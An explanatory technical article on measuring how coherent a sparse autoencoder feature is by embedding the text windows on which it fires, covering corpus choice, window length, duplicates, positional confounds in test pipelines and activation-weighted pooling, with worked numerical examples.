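# Measuring how coherent a sparse autoencoder feature is by embedding its top-activating text

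## Features, embeddings and the idea behind the measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one thing, such as a bridge or a kind of programming error, and that a person can identify it by reading the text on which the feature fires. There are far too many features to check one by one in this way. A quicker check uses a separate model to turn the text on which a feature fires into vectors, then measures how close together those vectors lie. If the passages resemble one another, the feature probably has a single meaning; otherwise, it probably has several, or none that anyone can find.

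### From activity to features

The language model under study, here called the subject model, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each of its layers produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Reading these vectors one number (one neuron) at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to fire in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions be nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so its value alone mixes several concepts together.

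An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their design has two layers. The encoder takes the subject model's vector x, which has D entries, and computes one number for each of F features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

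Here W with the index i is a list of D weights for feature i, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from these numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

The decoder vector of feature i is that feature's direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity, and the constant λ sets the balance between them:

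$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_{i}\|\right]$$

The penalty is what makes the autoencoder sparse, since it drives most features to exactly zero at most tokens.

The activation of a feature at a token is f(x) times the length of the feature's direction. For example, suppose a feature in two dimensions has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8), offset −1.5 and a direction of length 1, so its activation equals f(x). At a token where the subject model's vector is (2, 1), the sum is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. At a token where the vector is (1, 0), the sum is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the activation is 0. Running a large body of text through both networks produces a table with a row for every token and a column for every feature, and nearly all its entries are zero. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million features,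 fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Other designs force sparsity directly. The SAEs in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) keep only the 32 largest activations at each token. All the features of one SAE together make up its dictionary.

### One meaning or several

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one meaning and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Here are two invented features, with italics on the tokens where they fire. The first is monosemantic and responds to lighthouses:

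- "the keeper climbed the *lighthouse* stairs at dusk to trim the lamp"
- "sailors steered by the *beam* from the headland until 1911"
- "a white *tower* on the reef, flashing every ten seconds"

The other is polysemantic:

- "knit two, *purl* two, repeat to the end of the row"
- "the judge *sentenced* him to eighteen months"
- "the oceanic plate *slides* beneath the continent"

Real features are less tidy. One that Templeton and colleagues label "transit infrastructure" fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Readers will disagree about whether this is one abstract meaning (ways of getting something through something else) or two or three. No formula for scoring features removes the need to judge where one meaning ends and the next begins.

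### Text as vectors

An embedding model turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the standard construction. A pretrained language model produces a vector for each token, and a pooling step combines these into one vector for the whole text, most simply by averaging them. Further training adjusts the network so that the vectors can be usefully compared.

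That last stage makes a large difference. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) first tested the language model BERT without further training, by averaging its token vectors and comparing the resulting similarities with labels for how closely pairs of sentences were related. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 over seven datasets, lower than the 0.61 from averaging plain word vectors with no language model. Training BERT on about a million labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

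Most current embedding models learn by contrast. Training presents a text x, a text y⁺ that belongs with it and N texts y⁻ that don't, and minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where s is the similarity of two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose τ is 0.1, the matching text scores 0.8 and there is a single mismatched text. If the mismatch scores 0.7, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 0.2, the loss is about 0.002, and there is almost nothing left to correct. So training pulls matching texts together and pushes the others away, for as long as the two are hard to tell apart.

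Which texts count as "matching" depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues list titles paired with their abstracts, questions with their answers, and social media posts with their comments. Closeness in such a space therefore depends heavily on shared subject matter, and presumably less on, say, a shared point of grammar, so the measure will suit some features much better than others.

The similarity s is normally the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

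$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For a and c = (4, −3), the dot product is 0, so the cosine is also 0.

Comparing texts by their embeddings is fast. If BERT reads both sentences of each pair together, finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million passes through the network, or 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. Embedding all 10,000 sentences took about 5 seconds, and computing the cosines took about 0.01 seconds. The embedding model can also be small. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Paulo and Belrose used on SAE features, has 22 million parameters. According to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2* page, it outputs 384 numbers per text and was trained on more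 than a billion sentence pairs.

### The measure in four steps

With these pieces in hand, the measure is a short chain.

1. Collect windows. Run a large body of text through the subject model and the SAE, find the tokens on which the feature fires hardest, and cut out a short stretch of text (a window) around each.
2. Embed and pool. Turn each window into a vector with the embedding model, and let tokens and windows with higher activations count for more. This is activation-weighted pooling.
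3. Average the similarities. Take the cosine for every pair of windows and average the results, which gives the within-feature similarity.
4. Compare with a baseline. Do the same with windows chosen without regard to the feature, which gives the baseline similarity, and see how far the feature's own figure lies above it.

This example uses the two invented features, with made-up cosines and equal weights. The three lighthouse windows form three pairs, with cosines of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, which average 0.55. The polysemantic feature's pairs score 0.08, 0.11 and 0.05, which average 0.08. If pairs of random windows average 0.06, the lighthouse feature is 0.49 above this baseline and the polysemantic feature is only 0.02 above it. The measure needs a baseline because unrelated texts don't reliably score zero, and with some embedding models they score well above zero.

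No paper seems to have combined all four steps for text. Paulo and Belrose embed activating text but don't weight it by activation, and the published score that does comes from work on images.

### Why not ask a language model?

Reading the windows by hand is not feasible at scale. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, but nearly 12 million were live. At one minute per feature, reading the windows for the live features would take one person close to a century of full-time work.

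Researchers usually use a language model to interpret features in two stages. In the open-source pipeline that the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024, an explaining model first receives passages with the activating tokens marked. In one set, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a good explanation would be something like "idioms". A scoring model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's behaviour. In simulation, it predicts the activation at every token. In detection, it only picks out which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens.

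Cost is one complaint, though a weaker one than it used to be. At mid-2024 prices, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and old model, at 1,300 dollars with the open model Llama 3.1 and 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. Most laboratories could afford 1,300 dollars, but the cost matters more to someone who wants to score dozens of dictionaries, or to score one repeatedly while it trains. EleutherAI's default explainer had 70 billion parameters, some three thousand times as many as the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

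A stronger objection is that an explanation's score reflects both the feature and the quality of the explanation. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explaining model might write "the word stop", which is too broad, or "stop after don't", which is too narrow. Either error can lower the score, and neither is a flaw in the feature. In EleutherAI's own results, better explaining models produced higher-scoring explanations for the same features, and the size of the scoring model shifted the scores even when the explanation stayed the same. Paulo and Belrose also object to the assumption that a feature's meaning must fit into a short phrase. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, and they test this by asking people and language models to spot an intruding passage.

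An embedding score needs no explanation, so it avoids that particular confusion. It brings in a dependence on the embedding model instead.

### An older problem: scoring topics

Researchers faced much the same question in the 2000s with topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into "topics", each a list of words with probabilities. The standard test of a topic model was how well it predicted the words of documents it had not seen. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the topics made sense to people. In their word-intrusion task, a person sees the five most probable words of a topic mixed with one word from elsewhere, the intruder, and tries to pick it out. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, nearly everyone picks *apple*. The score is the fraction of people who find the intruder. One topic from the New York Times had the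 words *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, and 87.5% of the participants picked *taxis*, which was one of the topic's own words. The models that predicted unseen documents better often had topics that made less sense to people.

Word intrusion needs paid annotators, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still names their cost as one of the main obstacles to using it. The field wanted an automatic substitute and settled on a statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which rewards a topic when its top words turn up together more often than chance would have it:

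$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\left(r/(pq)\right)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

Here p and q are the shares of text windows that contain the first and the second word of a pair, and r is the share that contains both. If two words each occur in 1% of text windows and occur together in 0.5%, the value is about 0.74.

Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018), in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, replaced the counts with inner products between the word vectors of a topic's top words. (With vectors of length 1, an inner product is a cosine.) They compared both scores with human ratings of 300 topics. On topics from a collection of newsgroup posts, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.74. The embedding score correlated at 0.82 with GloVe word vectors but only at 0.29 with Word2Vec vectors, although the words and the formula were the same. For training, they also built a version that weights each word by its weight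 in the topic, which is similar to activation weighting for a feature. *Pre-training is a Hot Topic* (2020) also measures coherence by the average cosine over a topic's top ten words.

*Evaluation of Thematic Coherence in Microblogs* (2021) extended the approach from single words to short texts. Three journalists rated clusters of tweets as good, intermediate or bad. Scores that compared pairs of tweets using models of words in context tracked coherence more reliably than scores based on topic words. A cluster of tweets is similar to the set of text windows on which a feature fires.

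A coherence score validated on one generation of models may not be reliable on the next. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than their rivals, and found that none had run a systematic human evaluation. When Hoyle and colleagues ran one, they found differences between models in the automatic score that did not appear in the human judgements. Researchers had validated NPMI on older topic models and continued to trust it for neural ones.

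Similarity of activating text is also a proxy for monosemanticity, not its definition. Monosemanticity concerns what a feature responds to, while the score measures how similar the surrounding passages are, as represented by a different model. A feature that fires on the word "however" in text on any subject has one meaning, but its passages are dissimilar. If a feature fires on both oven temperatures and the names of herbs, it has two meanings, but its passages may be very similar because they all come from recipes.

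## Choosing which text to embed

The text windows collected for a feature limit what the later steps can detect. The researcher chooses a corpus, how much of it to scan, which activating tokens to keep, and how long a window to cut around each one. Each of these choices can raise or lower a feature's score without any change in the feature itself.

### The corpus

If the scan covers only court records, the invented feature that fires on *purl*, *sentenced* and *slides* would show only its legal side, and its windows would look as coherent as the lighthouse ones. A narrow corpus also raises every feature's score, because any two passages from court records are fairly similar. If random windows average 0.06 in web text and 0.35 in court records, a feature whose court-record windows average 0.45 is 0.10 above the court-record baseline but would appear to be 0.39 above baseline if compared with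 web text. Taking the baseline from the same corpus corrects the inflated score, but it can't show that the feature also fires on text about knitting and geology.

The size and source of the scanned text also affect how many features fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in stretches of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. With text from the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, even at 256 tokens. A feature that looks dead in one scan may therefore fire on different text or in longer stretches.

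A fixed number of top windows is also a less strict selection for rare features. The top 20 windows are the strongest 10% for a feature that fired 200 times, but the strongest 0.02% for one that fired 100,000 times. Comparing their scores is therefore a little unfair to the rare feature.

How much does the corpus change scores in practice? van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features on the Pile, on a cleaned web corpus called C4, on Wikipedia and on program code. They used scores based on explanations, not embedding similarity. To measure stability they computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

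$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that each feature keeps its score on every corpus. For the small model Pythia-160M, the value was 0.028 for simulation scores and 0.151 for detection scores, so little of the variation reflected a stable property of the feature. This instability was not visible in the average scores, since mean detection only ranged from 0.655 to 0.688.

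Some change in scores between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for Python syntax ought to score differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general text, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one still overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten highest on the other. Small samples may be part of the reason. Each corpus supplied only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and 143 of the 258 Pythia features that fired on the Pile sample had ten activating sequences.

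Paulo and colleagues had found that using text from the SAE's own training data made little difference to explanation scores. The two results are compatible if changing the corpus raises some features' scores and lowers others' while the average stays about the same. That would be tolerable when comparing whole dictionaries, but a problem when picking out the most coherent features.

### A warning from BERT

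Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly a single corpus can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 entries from a random subset of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each sentence, they kept the final-layer vector at the marker token that starts every input. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron. To study a neuron, they sorted the sentences by its value and read the top ten.

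On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences asked what Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears meant by a song title. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences opened with dates and reported events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have been fairly confident about what the neuron represents, but would have reached a different conclusion from each list.

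To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets came from neurons, some from random directions in BERT's space, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset they were reading but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
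|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions showed patterns in their top ten texts as often as neurons did. We don't expect a random direction to encode a concept, so such a pattern is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

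Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a mostly geometric explanation. The four datasets occupy regions of BERT's space that are distinct enough for a linear classifier to usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences that lie close together tend to be alike. The most extreme sentences in one dataset along any direction may well lie close together, so they can resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent anything they share.

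They tested this by measuring how similar each top-activating sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, to the other top-activating sentences, and to ten random sentences. Similarity was the dot product between sentence vectors. For neuron 65, which annotators had found meaningful, the similarities among top sentences overlapped substantially with those to nearest neighbours. For neuron 44, which looked meaningless, the top sentences were no closer to each other than to random ones.

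A "locality score" puts a number on the overlap between the first two sets. Draw a histogram of each set, using the same bands of similarity for both, and let aₖ and bₖ be the two counts in band k. Then

$$L = \frac{\sum_k \min(a_k, b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k, b_k)}$$

For example, with counts of (0, 2, 8) and (4, 4, 2), the minima add up to 4 and the maxima to 16, so L is 0.25. Identical histograms give 1. L averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for meaningless ones. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), though it was not significant at the usual 0.05 level within either Wikipedia dataset alone.

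Both averages are tiny on a scale that runs to 1. The result supports a link between closeness and apparent meaning better than it supports the paper's stronger claim that the patterns arise *primarily* from local geometry. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a match between top sentences and nearest neighbours is ambiguous by itself, since a real concept could also produce it. But when the pattern changes from one dataset to the next, a single concept can't be responsible for it.

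The paper did find some directions that were consistent across datasets. Depending on the dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. This was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would give.

The same problem applies to the embedding measure, which also compares how close together top-activating text and random text are. Passages can score highly because they share a real concept or merely because they lie in the same neighbourhood. SAE features should be less vulnerable to this than BERT neurons, because training pushes them to be inactive on most text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence. The embedding model is also separate from the subject model, but this is only a limited safeguard because both models probably place passages on the same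 topic close together.

An easy precaution is to take windows from several corpora and measure the similarity of pairs from different corpora. Suppose a feature behaves like neuron 221, and a researcher takes five windows from each of three corpora. Pairs within a corpus have a cosine of 0.5, so any single corpus gives a score of 0.5. Pairs across corpora have a cosine of 0.1. Pooling all 15 windows gives 30 within-corpus pairs and 75 cross-corpus pairs, so the average falls to (30 × 0.5 + 75 × 0.1)/105 ≈ 0.21. The cross-corpus pairs alone average 0.1, and this is the figure to compare with random cross-corpus pairs.

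### Strongest windows or the whole range

Most people who inspect a feature start with the text windows where it fires most strongly. This usually makes the feature look more coherent than it is. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations generated from top windows were concise, specific and good at ruling out text where the feature didn't fire, but they often missed text where it fired weakly. Explanations generated from the whole range of activations covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

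Other scores also drop when the sample doesn't favor the text that activates the feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower interpretability scores on random fragments than on a mix of top and random ones. It also cautions that activations are heavy-tailed, so a small random sample will often miss the few fragments with very large values. A low score on random fragments can therefore understate how interpretable the feature is.

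Paulo and Belrose sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and drew all the activating windows for a test from the same decile. Embedding scores were higher in the upper deciles, where people also find the task easier. They then used AUROC to measure whether embeddings could tell one decile of a feature from another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores above a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Most pairs of deciles, even those far apart, came out close to 0.5, except for the top decile, at 0.64 to 0.70. They suggest that the surrounding text is similar across deciles and that the firing token itself carries most of the difference. A sample of only the top-activating text therefore comes from the decile least like the rest.

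Sampling equally from each decile gives, on average, the same mixture of windows as sampling at random, because each decile holds a tenth of the activations. The mixture just varies less from sample to sample. Paulo and colleagues found nearly identical distributions of explanation scores for the two methods. A compromise between top windows and random ones has to favour the top windows deliberately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this when it picks text for writing explanations, using up to ten top windows plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

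The remaining option is to use every active window and weight each by its activation. This is less similar to top-k than it sounds. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 windows, with an activation of 10 on 20 of them and 1 on the other 980. Pairs of strong windows have a cosine similarity of 0.6, pairs of weak windows 0.1, and mixed pairs 0.15.

| Sample | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Top 20 windows | 0.60 |
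| Random or equal by decile | 0.10 |
| All windows, each pair weighted by the product of its activations | 0.13 |

The weak windows outweigh the strong ones because there are so many more of them. Their activations total 980 units, compared with only 200 for the strong windows. All three figures are correct, but 0.60 describes the feature at full strength and 0.10 describes it on a typical firing, so anyone who reports only one figure should say which it is.

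A feature's score can depend on which of its top windows are drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten windows at random from each feature's top 100, five times, and generated and scored a new explanation for each draw. The intraclass correlation of the simulation scores was about zero on both of their subject models, so a feature's score on one draw gave almost no indication of its score on the next. A similarity score might be steadier because it doesn't depend on a generated explanation, but checking this by repeating the draw requires little more than embedding a few more windows.

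### How long a window should be

Window lengths vary widely across public test pipelines. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found windows of 17 tokens in older test runs on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their explanations, and 127 tokens in newer ones. The benchmark suite SAEBench uses 21 tokens, and Paulo and Belrose use 32.

A longer window tells the embedding model more about the subject of the passage and less about the token that fired. If the window's vector is a plain average of its token vectors, the firing token contributes 1/17, or about 6%, in the short windows and 0.8% in the long ones. For a feature about lighthouses this does no harm and may raise the score, since the extra text is probably also about ships and coasts. For a feature that fires on "however", the extra text is about anything at all, and the score sinks towards the baseline.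 Paulo and Belrose name low sensitivity to the firing token as the main weakness of embedding scores, and longer windows make it worse. (Giving more weight to the firing token is one response.)

Very short windows cause a different problem because they leave out context. An embedding model gives similar vectors to five tokens around the word "bank" whether the bank lends money or borders a river, so a feature that fires on both may score as coherent. A 32-token window also can't capture what a feature tracks over several paragraphs, a limit that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in their own pipeline. They also report that small changes in window length hardly affected explanation scores. Embedding scores may well be more sensitive, because a general-purpose embedding model can't focus on the marked tokens in a passage as a language model can.

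Whatever the snippet length, activations should be computed on the full text before it is cut. Chen recomputed activations for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia's stored 17-token snippets. Their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 when the usual start-of-text marker came first, but 0.082 without it. The correlation fell because the model produces an abnormally large vector at the first position, so without the marker, the first real word took a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. A scan that omitted the marker would tend to fill its list of top windows with whatever text came first.

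### Duplicates and overlaps

Web text repeats many passages, such as licence notices, cookie banners and syndicated news stories. Two copies of the same window have a cosine of 1, so a few copies can greatly raise a feature's average cosine. Suppose 8 of a feature's top 20 windows are the same licence notice and every other pair has a cosine of 0.1. The 20 windows make 190 pairs, and 28 of these are pairs of copies. The average is (28 × 1 + 162 × 0.1)/190 ≈ 0.23, more than double the 0.1 it would be without the copies.

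Overlapping windows have the same effect but are harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose observed that many features fire on several adjacent tokens. If each active token gets its own 32-token window, the windows around two adjacent tokens share 31 of their 32 tokens. Keeping only the token with the strongest activation in each document removes the overlaps but leaves a smaller sample for rare features.

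A safer way to remove near-copies is to match on the text itself, for example by dropping windows that share a long run of words. Dropping windows whose embeddings are too close to another's would be a mistake, because it deletes the high cosines that the measure exists to find and affects very specific features the most. Text matching still requires judgement, since a feature may really respond to licence notices, and the copies are then valid examples of its one meaning. In that case, it is reasonable to keep one copy of each notice and let the score depend on how similar different notices are.

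The same text can also appear for many different features. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora data, the top-ten lists of the 768 neurons had 7,680 places but only 4,551 different sentences. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The repetition came from outliers, with the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filling 48% of all the places. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion, so repetition wasn't its cause. But repetition does mean that the scores of different features may depend on some of the same odd passages and are not independent of each other. No study seems to have measured how much removing duplicates changes an embedding score.

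### Where the firing token sits

The position of the firing token within the window can reveal the answer to a test. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, which tests whether marks are on the right tokens, for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The pipeline had cut the activating passages as 17-token windows around the feature's strongest token, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, while the marks in the non-activating passages almost never fell there.

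Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring both the explanation and the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages, was 0.979. Language models asked to judge the passages using the explanation averaged 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969.

The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks in non-activating passages had been at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have reliably beaten the language models. The counting rule uses only the number of rebuilt marks, so errors in their positions would not affect it.

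Whether the flaw has misled anyone is less clear. Chen had one commercial model predict activations for 49 features, on the stored snippets and on new 64-token windows with the peak at a random position. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the new windows, though the two sets also differed in length and make-up. The ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen concluded that the geometry confound was present but had not been shown to harm the ranking.

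A small piece of mathematics in the paper says how much a rule of this kind can gain. Let S be any fact about how someone built a test passage, such as whether its ninth token carries a mark. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of S among activating and non-activating passages. Then a rule that looks only at S has

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

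where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 98% of activating passages and 3% of the others have a mark on the ninth token, TV is 0.95 and the best possible rule scores 0.975. If the two distributions are the same, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat a coin toss.

Plain windows contain no marks, so an embedding model can't use these particular shortcuts, but how the windows are cut can still bias the score. Suppose the activating windows come from the middle of documents, centred on the peak, while the comparison windows are the first 32 tokens of random documents. Openings resemble each other because they are full of titles, dates and bylines. This raises the baseline, so every feature looks less coherent than it is. If the comparison windows instead mix more kinds of text than the activating windows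 do, the baseline falls and every feature looks more coherent than it is.

Cutting the activating and random windows by the same procedure fixes this. For each activating window, the researcher picks a random token from the same corpus and cuts a window around it as if it were the peak, with the same number of tokens on either side. The researcher also keeps only one window per document and removes duplicates in both sets. Any remaining gap in similarity can't come from how the windows were cut.

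Where to put the peak depends mostly on what the window should show. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* puts it last, after up to 32 preceding tokens. This suits a subject model that reads from left to right, because nothing after the peak can have influenced the activation. But some features relate more to the words that come next. Paulo and colleagues describe one that fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation and that has no simple description in terms of the text before it. A window that ends at the peak would cut off the words that such a feature's passages are likely to share.

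## Turning a window into one vector

Comparing the windows requires turning each one into a single vector. The simplest way is to embed the whole window. But the resulting vector represents the entire passage, even though the feature fired on only a word or two of it.

### Embedding the whole window

Paulo and Belrose embed whole windows with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which takes an unweighted average of its token vectors. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) examines this design in detail. The window's vector doesn't depend on the feature being measured. If one feature fires on *sentenced* and another on *eighteen* in "the judge sentenced him to eighteen months", the window has the same vector for both, even though the features are unrelated.

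Paulo and Belrose put << and >> around the firing tokens, but they doubt that an off-the-shelf embedding model interprets these marks correctly. You can explain the marks to a language model in its prompt, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes no such prompt and presumably treats them as odd punctuation. They suspect this is partly why their embedding scores agreed less well with human judgement than a language model's scores did. The marks also add the same few tokens to every window, which may make all the windows look slightly more alike.

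Brackets can work if the embedding model is trained to interpret them. In *SGPT*, Muennighoff (2022) built embedding models from GPT-style language models and fine-tuned some of them for search. Queries were put in square brackets and documents in curly ones to help the model tell them apart. Someone could train an embedding model to read activation marks in the same way, but they would need many examples of marked text, with labels for which marked words belong together. The measure would then take more work than one that uses a ready-made model.

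### Weighting tokens by activation

The alternative is to leave the text alone and change the average. Let hₜ be the embedding model's vector for token t, and aₜ the feature's activation there. Activation-weighted pooling gives the window the vector

$$v = \frac{\sum_t a_t h_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

Tokens where the feature is inactive get zero weight, and a token with an activation of 6 gets three times the weight of one with an activation of 2. The activation is a natural weight because it determines how much of the feature's direction the SAE adds to its reconstruction at that token.

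For example, two windows might have four tokens each, with two-dimensional vectors. The first dimension represents what the firing words have in common, and the second represents the subject of the passage, which differs between the windows.

| Token | Window A | Window B | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 6 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

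Plain averaging gives (0.5, 0.75) for A and (0.5, −0.75) for B. Their cosine is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.5625}{0.25 + 0.5625} \approx -0.38$$

With activation weights, A becomes (6 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1))/8 = (1, 0.25), and B becomes (1, −0.25). The cosine is now

$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{1 + 0.0625} \approx 0.88$$

The same two windows look opposed under one rule and nearly identical under the other.

Dividing by the total activation doesn't change the cosine, which ignores length. But it gives a window with activations of 0.6 and 0.2 the same vector as one with 6 and 2, so any weighting by how strongly a whole window fires has to come later, when the windows are averaged.

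The formula also fails on a baseline window where the feature never fires, because it divides zero by zero. One remedy is to match each baseline window with an activating window and copy its activations across, position by position. The weights are then equally concentrated in both sets of windows. Using plain averages for the baseline would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of the pooling rule.

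Using the subject model's own token vectors would remove the need for a second model, but those vectors would look somewhat alike even for a feature with no clear meaning. The feature fires on a token because the subject model's vector there points far enough along the feature's encoder weights, so vectors selected this way share a component by construction.

No published work seems to weight an embedding model's token vectors by SAE activations. The closest method is the image score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which weights whole images, rather than parts of an image, by how strongly they activate a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead sums the SAE activations themselves over a text's tokens and uses the totals to classify the text. The case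 for activation-weighted pooling of tokens therefore rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

### When weighting lowers the similarity

Weighting helped in the example because the firing words were alike and the passages were not. A topic feature can have the opposite pattern, where the passages share a subject but the firing words are quite different. For example, a seafaring feature might fire on *anchor* in one window, *tide* in the next and *mutiny* in a third.

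For example, windows C and D could both have the same activations as before, 0, 6, 2 and 0. Window C has token vectors (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and window D is the same except that its second token is (−1, 1). The plain averages are (0.25, 1) and (−0.25, 1), with a cosine of 0.88. The weighted averages are (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, 1), with a cosine of 0.28. The cosine falls because weighting raises the second token's share of the average from one quarter to three quarters, and that is the only token where the windows differ.

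Features that fire on varied words are common enough to matter. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text so that it activates a chosen feature, classifies 207 SAE features by the variety of their vocabulary and by whether they fire locally, regionally or globally. Of the 81 features with low variety, 50 are local and 16 global. Of the 57 with high variety, 12 are local and 27 global. These features belong to a benchmark, so the proportions in a whole dictionary may differ, but the pattern is what we'd expect if some features track particular words and others track a passage's topic.

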